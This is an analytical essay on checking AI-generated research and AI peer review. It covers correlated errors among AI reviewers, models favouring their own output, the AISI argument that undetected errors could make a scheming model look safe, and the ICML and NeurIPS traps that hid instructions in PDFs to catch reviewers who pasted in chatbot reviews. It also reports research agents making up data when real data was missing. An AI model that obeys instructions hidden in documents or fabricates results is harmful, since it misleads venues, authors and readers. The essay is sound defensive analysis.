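Asking for data takes little effort and can lead authors to find their own errors before anyone else examines the data. In *Ask, and it shall be given you*, Bramley (2024) followed 68 trials after the journal *Anaesthesia* asked their authors for patient records and code. Authors supplied the records for 87% of the trials and the code for 35%. For six trials (9%), the authors found errors in their own manuscripts after the request, without further prompting. One group withdrew its paper and never sent the data.

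Some of this would carry over to AI authors. A research agent could check its own numbers before submitting them, and a venue could refuse any paper that arrives without its files. But Carlisle mostly caught people who had copied and pasted spreadsheet rows. An agent that generates fake data with a program doesn't need to copy rows, so that kind of inspection would probably find much less.

If a study's data are a language model's answers to 1,000 questions, a reviewer can check them by asking the questions again, whereas nobody can repeat a patient's operation to check a spreadsheet in a medical study. Replication, in which other researchers repeat a study, is slow and rare in most human science because it is expensive and does little for a career. A venue could make it routine for short computational experiments, but only if the model that the author used is still available.

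The venue can rerun a sample of the results instead of all of them. Suppose a paper reports 20 results, four of them invented, and the venue picks five at random to rerun. It has a 72% chance of picking at least one invented result. If only one result is invented, the chance falls to 25%, so the venue should always rerun the result that the main conclusion depends on. It must also choose the others after the author has submitted the files, or a dishonest author could invent only results that won't be rerun.

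Long training runs are much harder to check. If an experiment used thousands of processors for a month, hardly any venue could afford to repeat it. A reviewer could still test the finished model, or rerun a short, randomly chosen stretch of the training from a saved copy. These checks would show whether the model behaves as the author reports, but not how many other models the author trained and discarded. Suppose a paper reports that a new training method stops a model from deceiving its users. The submitted model might pass every test even if nine others trained in the same way still deceived users, and a reviewer would need trustworthy logs of all ten to find out.

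Some alignment research has no experiments to rerun. A paper might argue, for example, that a method for supervising AI systems will keep working when those systems are much more capable than their supervisors. Computers can check a mathematical proof if the author writes it in a formal language, and Ding and colleagues consider this the most reliable kind of verification. But the checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Someone still has to judge whether the assumptions are true of real AI systems, and a fluent author can make doubtful ones sound natural. A venue could at least require the author to name an observation that would prove the argument wrong, so that reviewers have something to test.

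## Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

A reviewer can have the full records of an experiment and still miss what is wrong with it. Adding reviewers is the obvious remedy and costs very little when they are AI systems, but it helps only if the reviewers miss different things.

Suppose a paper has a serious flaw, and each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing it. If they err independently, all three miss it 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that half the time the three effectively share a single judgement, so that they all catch the flaw or all miss it. The chance that all three miss it becomes 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.027, or about 16%, which is six times as high. More reviewers of the same kind barely help:

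| Reviewers | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, if they share a judgement half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 15.0% |

Two independent reviewers do better than any number of reviewers who share a judgement half the time.

### Shared scores and shared errors

The AI reviewers' scores at Agents4Science had an average correlation of 0.48, but this doesn't show how many errors they shared. Two reviewers' verdicts can be this correlated even if their errors are independent. For example, if half of all papers are sound, and each reviewer judges 85% of the sound papers and 85% of the unsound ones correctly, the correlation between their verdicts is (2 × 0.85 − 1)² = 0.49.

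Measuring shared errors requires questions with known answers, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

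Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts error correlations into a number of independent votes. If n reviewers have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

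Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may just be a minority opinion. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six votes.

Kohli's models are fairly old by now. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones on choosing the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel that labelled products for online shops. The results vary, but no panel came close to its nominal size:

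| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 5 small open models with 2 prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last panel was by far the more accurate of the two that Hossain and colleagues tested, even though it looks the worst. On the same 400 questions, a majority of the three leading models was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the small models. Independent reviewers are of little use if they are bad at reviewing. With a very good panel, the danger is that an editor will treat three approvals as three separate pieces of evidence.

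Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models don't share blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It measures error as the difference between each forecast and what happened, and when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

### Favouring familiar work

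Errors that reviewers share do more damage when the author shares them too. AI reviewers may also be too lenient with work by the same model. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes early evidence from a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models could recognise their own text and rated it higher. The study's training experiments suggested that the recognition caused the preference. But later work found that much of the apparent preference reflected real differences in quality, and that only about half of the significant cases remained significant when researchers retested them with the authors' identities hidden.

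*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) is the best test on recent models, and it separates favouritism from quality. The researchers had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven.

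On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight showed this bias, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's bias was about one place. It ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the whole panel ranked them first 69% of the time.

Hiding the authors' names, a standard safeguard in human review, did not reduce the bias, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. So the models were probably responding to something in the answers, such as style or the kind of evidence they cite. The outside models could also be wrong, and doctors had not finished checking the rankings.

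Familiarity seems to explain a good part of the effect. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) studied four older families of open models and never let a model judge its own text. Judges still supported work from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. This text was also easier for them to predict word by word, and accounting for predictability shrank the measured preference by 61%.

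Other studies found less favouritism. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude models favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral models did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of favouritism among leading models. However, it looked for judges that gave their own family lower failure rates than other families. This comparison can miss a judge that is too lenient on a weak model from its own family.

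The evidence that AI reviewers favour AI-written papers in general is weaker. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human ones. When people compared 15 pairs of one human and one AI paper, they preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. But the researchers chose the pairs with the largest gaps in AI scores, so this exaggerates how much people and AI reviewers usually disagree. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) generated AI reviews for 60 AI-assisted papers and 480 human ones from ICLR 2025. The AI reviews were more favourable than human reviews to both groups, and did not especially favour the AI-assisted papers.

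A model might overrate a paper because it recognises its own writing, because it favours the style, or because it makes the same mistakes as the author. Having another model paraphrase the paper might remove the first two causes, but not the third. If author and reviewer both wrongly treat a statistical test as suitable for the data, the reviewer will approve the test however the paper is worded. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same error, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

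Two models with the same blind spot don't need an agreement for one to miss the other's errors, so there is no coordination for investigators to find. A collusion ring has to recruit members and get them assigned to the right papers, which can leave traces in the records of who bid on and reviewed which papers.

### Safety assessments that are convincing but wrong

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that undetected errors could cause automated alignment research to fail even if no AI system tries to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of research agents studies whether the next one is safe. The results feed into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the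 estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

Their argument has four steps:

1. **Many tasks lack clear criteria.** Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. They study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and someone has to judge what the results imply about the real one. People are often bad at such judgements.
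2. **Errors go unnoticed.** Training agents on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that tells the model what the test is about.
3. **People or agents count correlated evidence as independent.** Agents with the same training may write many papers that all rely on one doubtful assumption.
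4. **The correction may come too late.** In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. In alignment, a mistake may come to light only after a developer has deployed a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten reassuring papers that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers how much this could matter, suppose we start with a 50% chance that a model is scheming. A safe model always produces a reassuring result, and a scheming model does so half the time. After ten independent reassuring papers, the chance that the model is scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

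Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers would be reassuring whatever the model was like. A scheming model then produces ten reassuring papers with probability 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1, or about 10.1%. The chance that the model is scheming is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9%, more than 90 times the first estimate. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would hardly change that estimate. Ordinary peer review could easily miss this, because reviewers judge one paper at a time and the mistake is in how the papers are combined.

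The most convincing reply is that agents can safely automate the parts of alignment research with measurable results, such as writing code, proving theorems or improving a score on a held-out test, and leave the rest to people. Shared blind spots matter much less in these tasks because success is measured by a test. Bowkis and colleagues expect early automation to look roughly like this, but they point out that apparently measurable tasks contain hidden judgements. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for. Even if agents do all the measurable work well, someone still has to judge what the scores imply about a more capable model.

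*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by an AISI researcher, argues that people who make AI more capable can safely learn from benchmarks and profits, while alignment researchers may have no equally direct and safe feedback. One reader replied in the comments that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between models. If that continues, each safety assessment has to extrapolate only a short distance, and some errors may surface while the models are still too weak to do much harm.

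The same reader noted that humans also struggle without measurable goals. This is a fair point, since the alternative to automated research is flawed human research. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons why AI errors would be harder to catch, but they don't measure the difference, and they accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They see two main ways forward, which are to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill transfers, or to break hard questions into parts that people can check. The second approach still requires combining correlated answers correctly, which they think existing methods can't do.

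### Reviewers from different developers

CrossAudit, a system by Dong and Chen, requires the AI reviewer and the research agent to come from different developers. Ordinary scripts check each piece of work first, and no model can overrule them. The reviewer then checks the work against rules written by a person, and can block it only by citing a rule. If the agent and reviewer can't settle a problem within a set number of rounds, three by default, a person decides.

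Dong and Chen tested two reviewers on 30 artificial work packages, with 43 defects planted across 20 of them. A Claude-based reviewer found 38 defects and approved all ten clean packages. GPT-5.1 found 41 under the more lenient scoring, but it blocked all 30 packages, so its verdicts did not distinguish clean packages from defective ones. One reason was that GPT-5.1, unlike Claude, literally applied a rule that every number must have a source.

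The test can't show whether using a reviewer from a different developer helps. A script had generated the packages, so neither model was reviewing work from its own family. The answer key had also been public from the start. Dong and Chen learned of this mistake when a model from another developer audited their project. That audit is an example of cross-developer review working, but there was no same-developer audit to compare it with.

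Studies of shared errors suggest that drawing reviewers from different model families brings only a modest gain. *SynthAVE* reports the most favourable result, an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By Kohli's formula, three reviewers would then be worth 1.5 independent votes if they came from one family and 1.8 if they came from three. In Kohli's own panel the difference was much smaller, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from different developers (0.42) and three Gemini models (0.40).

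A venue should still choose a reviewer model from a different developer than the author model's, because this is easy to do and stops a model from judging its own work. But it shouldn't expect the two models' errors to be independent. Drawing reviewer models at random makes it harder for an author to get a lenient reviewer, but it doesn't remove blind spots that all the models share either.

Adding weaker models increases independence more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But its accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and three of the leading models were more accurate alone.

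### Planting flaws to see what everyone misses

Most of these studies tested short answers, not papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI review systems, some of which were the same model with different settings. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

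This is much more encouraging than the voting studies, partly because Litvak counted an error as found if any system mentioned it. In a majority vote, two careless reviewers can outvote a good one. But the 11 systems produced 3,641 comments, including duplicates, or about 364 per paper, and Litvak didn't check how many were wrong. An editor would need some way to sort through them.

In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information that a reader would need. In one case, the deleted text included a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. If the systems had missed errors independently, the expected number of errors missed by all 11 would be about 0.015. Some errors are harder to catch than others, but a venue still needs to know about weaknesses its reviewers share.

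A venue could run the same test on its own panel. If three reviewers each miss 30% of planted flaws and their misses are independent, all three should miss about three flaws in 100. If all three miss the same 16, their blind spots overlap heavily. The venue should also include papers with no planted flaws to count false alarms. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes a more careful test, which breaks the logic of a sound paper and compares reviews of the original and altered papers, so that a complaint the reviewer would have made anyway doesn't count as detecting the flaw.

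The result depends heavily on who plants the flaws. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything. Litvak also designed the test with help from Claude, and then several Claude models took it. A model may be bad at inventing the same flaws it is bad at noticing. For alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors across a collection of papers and another look for them with AI help. This could also reveal mistakes in how people combine the papers' evidence.

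### Different evidence, different methods and human checks

Rewording the instructions doesn't make reviewers more independent. When Kohli tried other prompts, the nine models were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors.

Reviewers who see different material or do different work may have a better chance of catching errors the author missed. One could read the study plan and list what the paper must contain before reading the paper, which might catch omissions. Another could rerun the code without seeing the reported results, and a script could check the arithmetic. Dong and Chen describe an AI auditor that kept miscalculating a unit conversion even though it had the right constant, while a four-line script got every case right.

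In the example at the start of this section, three reviewers all miss a flaw 16% of the time. Adding a fourth reviewer of the same kind would lower this only to 15.4%. Adding instead a check that misses half of all flaws, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 8%, even though that check is worse than any of the three reviewers. Litvak saw something similar with Refine.ink, a commercial review tool. It found only 57 errors but added more new ones to the best model's list than any other system did. It also cost about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

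Human spot checks can reveal errors that all the models share if people also check papers the panel agreed on. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, and people who checked only the split decisions would have missed those errors.

Random human checks are more useful for measuring the problem than for fixing it. Suppose 5% of the papers a panel approves have a serious flaw, and a human checker catches 70% of such flaws. Checking 50 papers at random gives an 83% chance of finding at least one flawed paper. But if the panel approved 1,000 papers, nearly all the flawed ones would still get through, and the venue would have to change the panel to prevent that. Human checkers are also likely to miss the errors that most worry Bowkis and colleagues, which remain because training has removed the ones people notice.

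### Why conflict-of-interest rules are not enough

Conflict-of-interest rules for human reviewers cover relationships but not shared training. People trained in the same tradition can share blind spots too, but journals rarely try to measure this.

A rule that only bars models from reviewing their own family's work would still let models from rival companies review each other's, although they may have learned from much of the same text. The rule would also need to limit shared errors, so that a venue doesn't fill a panel with models that miss the same planted flaws far more often than chance would explain.

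Few people would review hundreds of test papers, but a model can do it overnight. The venue would have to repeat the test whenever a developer updated a model. It would also have to use papers from its own field, because the correlation between models' errors can differ from one set of questions to another. Hossain and colleagues found that the same three Gemini models had an error correlation of 0.42 on one set and 0.32 on another.

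## Catching and punishing those who break the rules

Rules against cheating do little unless a venue can identify offenders and respond in a way that matters to them. The best-documented attempt was at ICML 2026, where the organisers hid instructions in papers to find human reviewers who were secretly using AI.

### The trap at ICML 2026

ICML had two policies on AI in reviewing. One banned language models completely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own wording, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban for their own papers, and ICML warned reviewers that breaking their assigned policy could get their own submissions rejected. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that every reviewer they put under the ban had either asked for it or said that either policy was fine.

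The organisers hid text in the PDFs they sent to reviewers, asking any AI reader to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would probably submit a review containing both.

There are 170,000 × 169,999 / 2, or about 14.4 billion, possible pairs, each equally likely to be drawn. A person could still use both phrases by accident, especially in a long review. If a review happens to contain ten phrases from the list, those ten make 45 pairs, and the chance that one of them is the pair for that paper is 45 in 14.4 billion, or about 3 in a billion. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, the chance of even one accidental match would be about 0.00017. ICML's own figure for the whole conference is 0.0001.

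*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method and explains why the random draw matters. Ordinary AI-text detectors look for features that are rare in human writing, so someone who naturally writes like a language model may be accused repeatedly. But a person's writing habits can't make them likely to use two phrases that the organisers drew at random for one paper.

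The 0.0001 figure accounts only for reviews that contain the phrases by chance. A reviewer who noticed the hidden text might also quote the phrases to report them, so a person checked every flagged review.

The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted the reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Many authors have to review for ICML in return for submitting a paper, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing on those terms. The organisers rejected the 497 papers tied to these 398 people, about 2% of all submissions, even if the co-authors had no idea what the reviewer was doing. The reviewers were punished for breaking a promise, and Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

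### How much the trap missed

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap was easy to avoid. It was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the chatbot's answer. The researchers expected to catch only the most careless offenders.

Dudík and ten co-authors, several of whom also ran the conference, looked for the rest with an anonymous survey in July 2026. It drew 1,486 responses from reviewers and the more senior people who oversee them. This was the survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. It would be misleading to set that figure beside the 1% of reviews that the trap caught, because the percentages have different denominators:

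| Measure | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews caught, whole conference | about 1% | all reviews |
| Reviews caught under the ban | 1.5% | roughly 53,000 reviews |
| Reviewers caught under the ban | about 5% | roughly 11,000 reviewers |
| Reviewers under the ban who admitted using AI | 22.5% | 732 survey responses |

Even the last two rows measure different things. The survey counted any use, including asking a chatbot to explain a method, while the trap could detect only text that a reviewer had copied from one. The survey also left out everyone the trap had caught. Respondents were volunteers, and reviewers who had won awards for their work were overrepresented, although adjusting for this only changed the result to 23.3%. Some respondents presumably didn't admit their use.

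If 22.5% of the uncaught reviewers under the ban used AI, the trap would have missed about 2,400 people and caught roughly one offender in six. This rough estimate is the closest available to a detection rate for a real conference.

Results from the commercial detector Pangram suggest even wider use. It labeled only 52.2% of a sample of reviews for papers under the ban as human-written. It labeled the rest as AI text or a mixture of the two, a category that would include human reviews polished by a model.

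Many people who admitted breaking the rules blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. Even under the permissive policy, which allowed some uses, 155 of 425 reviewers (36.5%) reported at least one use that it explicitly prohibited.

The ban also made little difference to acceptance rates. Among papers whose authors allowed either policy, the organisers randomly assigned a tenth to the ban. They accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were almost identical. The ban did change reviewers' behaviour. Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written when the reviewer had been randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35.4% when the reviewer had not. Ordinary AI help therefore seems fairly harmless to decisions on average. The experiment can't show what happens when an author has manipulated a paper and the reviewer secretly relies on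 a chatbot that follows the manipulation.

### Objections at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS, which used a similar trap later in 2026, had a stricter rule. Its handbook allowed reviewers to use a language model only for designated papers, and only the model that NeurIPS supplied. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes what happened when reviewers found the hidden text.

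Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents before reading them, which made some of the instructions visible. Auer assumed that the paper's authors had put them there and initially rejected the paper. After finding instructions in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit, Auer withdrew the objection. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The organisers told anyone who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but this advice didn't reach reviewers who lowered a score without contacting them.

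Auer also objects to the principle, arguing that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed, and in the copy of her own paper that NeurIPS had prepared for its reviewers. She thinks using such traps blames reviewers for deeper problems in the system.

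Nihar Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair and helped invent the method, replies that researchers there gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted-in AI reviews. Shah is not a neutral judge, but the objection about trust seems weaker when reviewers have agreed to a rule and the check is public knowledge. The harm to authors is more serious. A venue can reduce it by telling reviewers to report any strange text without changing the score, and by keeping the author's original file to see who added what.

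The NeurIPS organisers said that they couldn't discuss the instructions in detail without making them less effective. Outsiders therefore can't work out the risk of false alarms, which depends on how many phrases the organisers choose from. One design that Rao and colleagues tested has only 1,200 possible openings for a review, so it could produce up to about 44 accidental matches in 53,000 human reviews. A conference could publish the size of its list and how it draws phrases while keeping the phrases secret.

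### When models stop obeying

This kind of trap works only while language models obey instructions hidden in the papers they read. Shortly before ICML's submission deadline, most of the models its organisers tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. AI developers are trying to reduce that rate, because the same weakness lets a dishonest author demand a good review. If the rate fell from 80% to 10%, a trap that now catches 795 reviews would catch about 100. Some respondents to the ICML survey called the method "already obsolete", since newer models and alert reviewers can get around it.

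Better-defended models therefore help honest authors but make it harder for conferences to enforce a ban on AI reviewing. A conference that deliberately uses AI reviewers can use the same technique to test whether a reviewer is safe. It could add a harmless instruction to include random phrases to a set of test papers, then check whether the phrases appear in the reviews. If they do, the model follows instructions placed in papers, so an author could control what it writes.

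The test is easy to run and has almost no false positives. Passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that obeys none of 300 such instructions could still have a true obedience rate of about 1%, and resisting a harmless request doesn't show that it would resist one that a trained attacker had tailored to the paper. The venue should therefore also test stronger attacks and compare the model's scores with and without them. The comparison matters because a model can report hidden text and still follow it, as DeepSeek-V3 did.

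A venue could continue testing during a real conference by running a second copy of the reviewer on a marked version of a paper and discarding that review, so that no author's result depended on the test. This would show whether a model update had made the reviewer more obedient.

Resisting instructions doesn't make a reviewer good at finding bad science, so the venue should screen for that separately. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a test that plants a realistic flaw in the design of a published experiment. People compare the original and altered designs without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair. Without these checks, a venue might reject a good reviewer for failing to report a flaw that didn't matter.

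### Why many flags are wrong

Few detectors have false-alarm rates as low as the ICML trap's. Suppose a venue receives 1,000 papers, 10 of which are written to manipulate the AI reviewer. Its detector catches 90% of the manipulative papers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 manipulative papers and about 10 of the 990 honest ones, so only about 9 of the 19 flags are correct, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all the papers correctly.

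The answer depends heavily on how common cheating is:

| Share of papers manipulated | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 91% |

In the middle row, a venue that rejects every flagged paper punishes more honest authors than cheats. Suppose instead that a person examines each flag, confirms 90% of the correct ones and mistakenly confirms 10% of the false ones. The venue then punishes about eight cheats and one honest author, so nearly nine in ten of the confirmed flags are right. One more cheat gets away than before, which seems acceptable.

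The check helps this much only if the person looks at different evidence. Rerunning the same detector would mostly repeat its mistakes, and someone who assumes the flag is right adds nothing. The checker can look for an embedded instruction by reading the author's original file, but suspicions about writing style are much harder to confirm.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, show how hard it is to enforce a rule that lets reviewers use AI only for polishing, as many conferences do. They took human reviews written before ChatGPT, asked a model to polish some of them without changing the content, and tested five detectors on the reviews. The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews as AI-generated. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. If all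 of them had been polished human reviews, a 3% error rate would have produced at least 2,250 false accusations, and a 0.1% rate at least 75.

### Who has to prove what

Conferences disagree about how far to trust a detector. In 2026, ICLR used detectors only to choose which papers to examine more closely. It said it would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. This protects honest authors well but lets through rule-breakers who check their references.

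The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, went much further. NeurIPS (2026) required people to write the text largely themselves. The chairs ran the Pangram detector on 969 submissions and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) with no normal right of appeal. They relied on the detector's score alone in 77 cases. In the others, they also considered evidence such as a false or missing statement about AI use, or an author with several suspicious papers. For another 123 papers, they gave authors a chance to prove that they had followed the rule by supplying a version history that showed the text before and after any AI editing.

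The chairs argued that heavy users of AI should have to prove they used it properly, since reviewers would otherwise have to do the checking. They also had some good evidence that the detector rarely leads to accusations against people who used no AI. None of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, had even half of its text flagged. Their evidence on borderline cases was weaker, because they tested different kinds of AI editing on only ten passages.

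Saha and colleagues point out that a high score over a whole paper is much safer to rely on than a flag on one passage if the detector's errors on different passages are independent, but one author's style runs through the whole paper. If the detector mistakes that style for AI writing once, it may do so on every page. Twenty flagged passages could then be much weaker evidence than they appear, just as ten similar reviewers are worth only a few independent ones.

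AI-written text wouldn't be an offence at a venue for research agents, but the venue would still have to decide who has to prove what. Demanding records is fairer there, because an agent can log every step automatically. An innocent operator could show which instructions the agent received and where a suspicious sentence came from.

Appeals would need protection too. A research agent can write a persuasive appeal in seconds, and if an AI system decides appeals, the text could contain embedded instructions, just as a paper can. The venue should allow one appeal per decision, base the outcome on evidence it can check, and let a person overrule the detector. It should also record how often appeals succeed, to check whether the false-alarm rate it assumed was right.

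### What a penalty has to outweigh

Catching cheats deters others only if cheating is a bad bet. Let G be the average gain from an attempt, p the chance of being caught and L the loss from the penalty. Cheating pays when

G > p × L

so the penalty has to be larger than G / p. Suppose an embedded instruction raises a paper's chance of acceptance by 30 percentage points, which makes it worth 0.3 of an accepted paper. If a venue catches one cheat in six, the penalty has to cost more than 1.8 accepted papers. If it catches nine in ten, a third of a paper is enough.

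People who break the rules can face large penalties. If someone colludes, NeurIPS can reject all their papers under review, bar them from reviewing, share their name with other conferences and inform their employer. The accused can respond, but the chairs' decision is final because a conference has little time.

The preprint server arXiv can suspend authors for a year if their paper contains clear proof that nobody checked an AI's output. CERN Courier (2026) gives the examples of invented references and leftover notes from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the year, some authors can post new work only if a reputable journal or conference has already accepted it, and arXiv typically lifts this restriction after three such papers. These penalties could seriously set back a doctoral student in a field where everyone reads preprints. Integrity experts welcomed the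 rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

People don't always do this calculation. The 398 ICML reviewers who lost papers had risked months of work to save a few hours. According to the formula, even a one-in-six chance of getting caught should have deterred them. They may have thought the chance was close to zero, or that what they were doing didn't count as breaking the rules. The formula helps estimate how large a penalty needs to be, but it doesn't guarantee that a large penalty will work.

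Raising penalties to make up for poor detection also increases the harm to people who are wrongly accused. In the example with 19 flags, the venue would punish ten honest authors along with the guilty ones unless a human check cleared them. That check needs to be more reliable when the penalty is harsher.

### Who pays when the author is an agent

Bans, retractions and lost reputations deter people because they damage careers. A research agent has no career to lose, and banning it has little effect if somebody can start an identical copy under another name in a minute. Rejection is also a weak deterrent if a paper costs only a few dollars to produce.

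Training agents on the penalties could help teach them not to cheat, but it rewards them for avoiding punishment, which they can do by behaving honestly or by cheating in ways that the venue doesn't notice. If the venue catches only one attempt to cheat in six, the training would reward the other five.

So the penalty has to fall on a person or a company. The obvious candidate is the operator, who chooses the task, submits the paper and benefits from its acceptance. Existing rules take a similar approach. NeurIPS doesn't allow AI systems to be authors, because authors must take responsibility for the work. In Research Information, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, says that authors are responsible for everything in a paper "irrespective of how the contents were generated". A venue for research agents could let an agent be the author and still require a named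 operator to accept responsibility for the paper.

This works well for a university or an established company, but badly for an operator who has no reputation and can open a new account. A refundable deposit would give such an operator something to lose. Suppose an accepted paper is worth $1,000 to the operator, so that the 30-point advantage is worth $300. With a one-in-six chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $1,800, which would shut out many honest researchers. With a 90% chance, about $330 would be enough. Better detection would therefore help honest authors a lot, provided it doesn't also produce more false alarms.

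The developer of the underlying model should bear some responsibility when an agent cheats without being told to. In Yang, Liu and Xu's tests, all seven models made up data when the real data was missing, and an operator who had asked for an honest experiment could hardly have prevented that. If the same fault turns up in papers from many unconnected operators, the model is the likely cause. It would be unfair to blame the developer when an operator ordered the cheating, so the venue needs the agent's instructions and logs to tell which happened.

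Sometimes there will be nobody to punish. The operator may have used a false identity and disappeared, and the model may be one that anyone can download and modify. A journal's ban would also have little effect on an AI company that runs its own research agents, because the company can act on their findings without publishing them.

arXiv's approach to very large physics collaborations may be a useful precedent. If someone submits a bad paper in the name of a team of thousands, CERN Courier reports, arXiv doesn't suspend everybody. It expects the collaboration to find the person who posted the paper without permission and impose the main penalty. A company with hundreds of agents could have a similar duty to find out which agent was at fault and why. But a collaboration has a shared reputation to protect, whereas a paper mill with hundreds of agents would have every reason to blame one of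 them and continue.

### Limiting the damage

When a penalty can't deter the author, the venue can still use disclosure to stop the harm from spreading. Operators should have to state which model and instructions they used, how many versions of the paper they submitted and where else they sent it. Dishonest operators will lie, but a false statement can be easier to prove than an intention to manipulate. The NeurIPS chairs, for example, rejected 22 position papers on weaker detector scores because the authors had denied using AI or said nothing about it.

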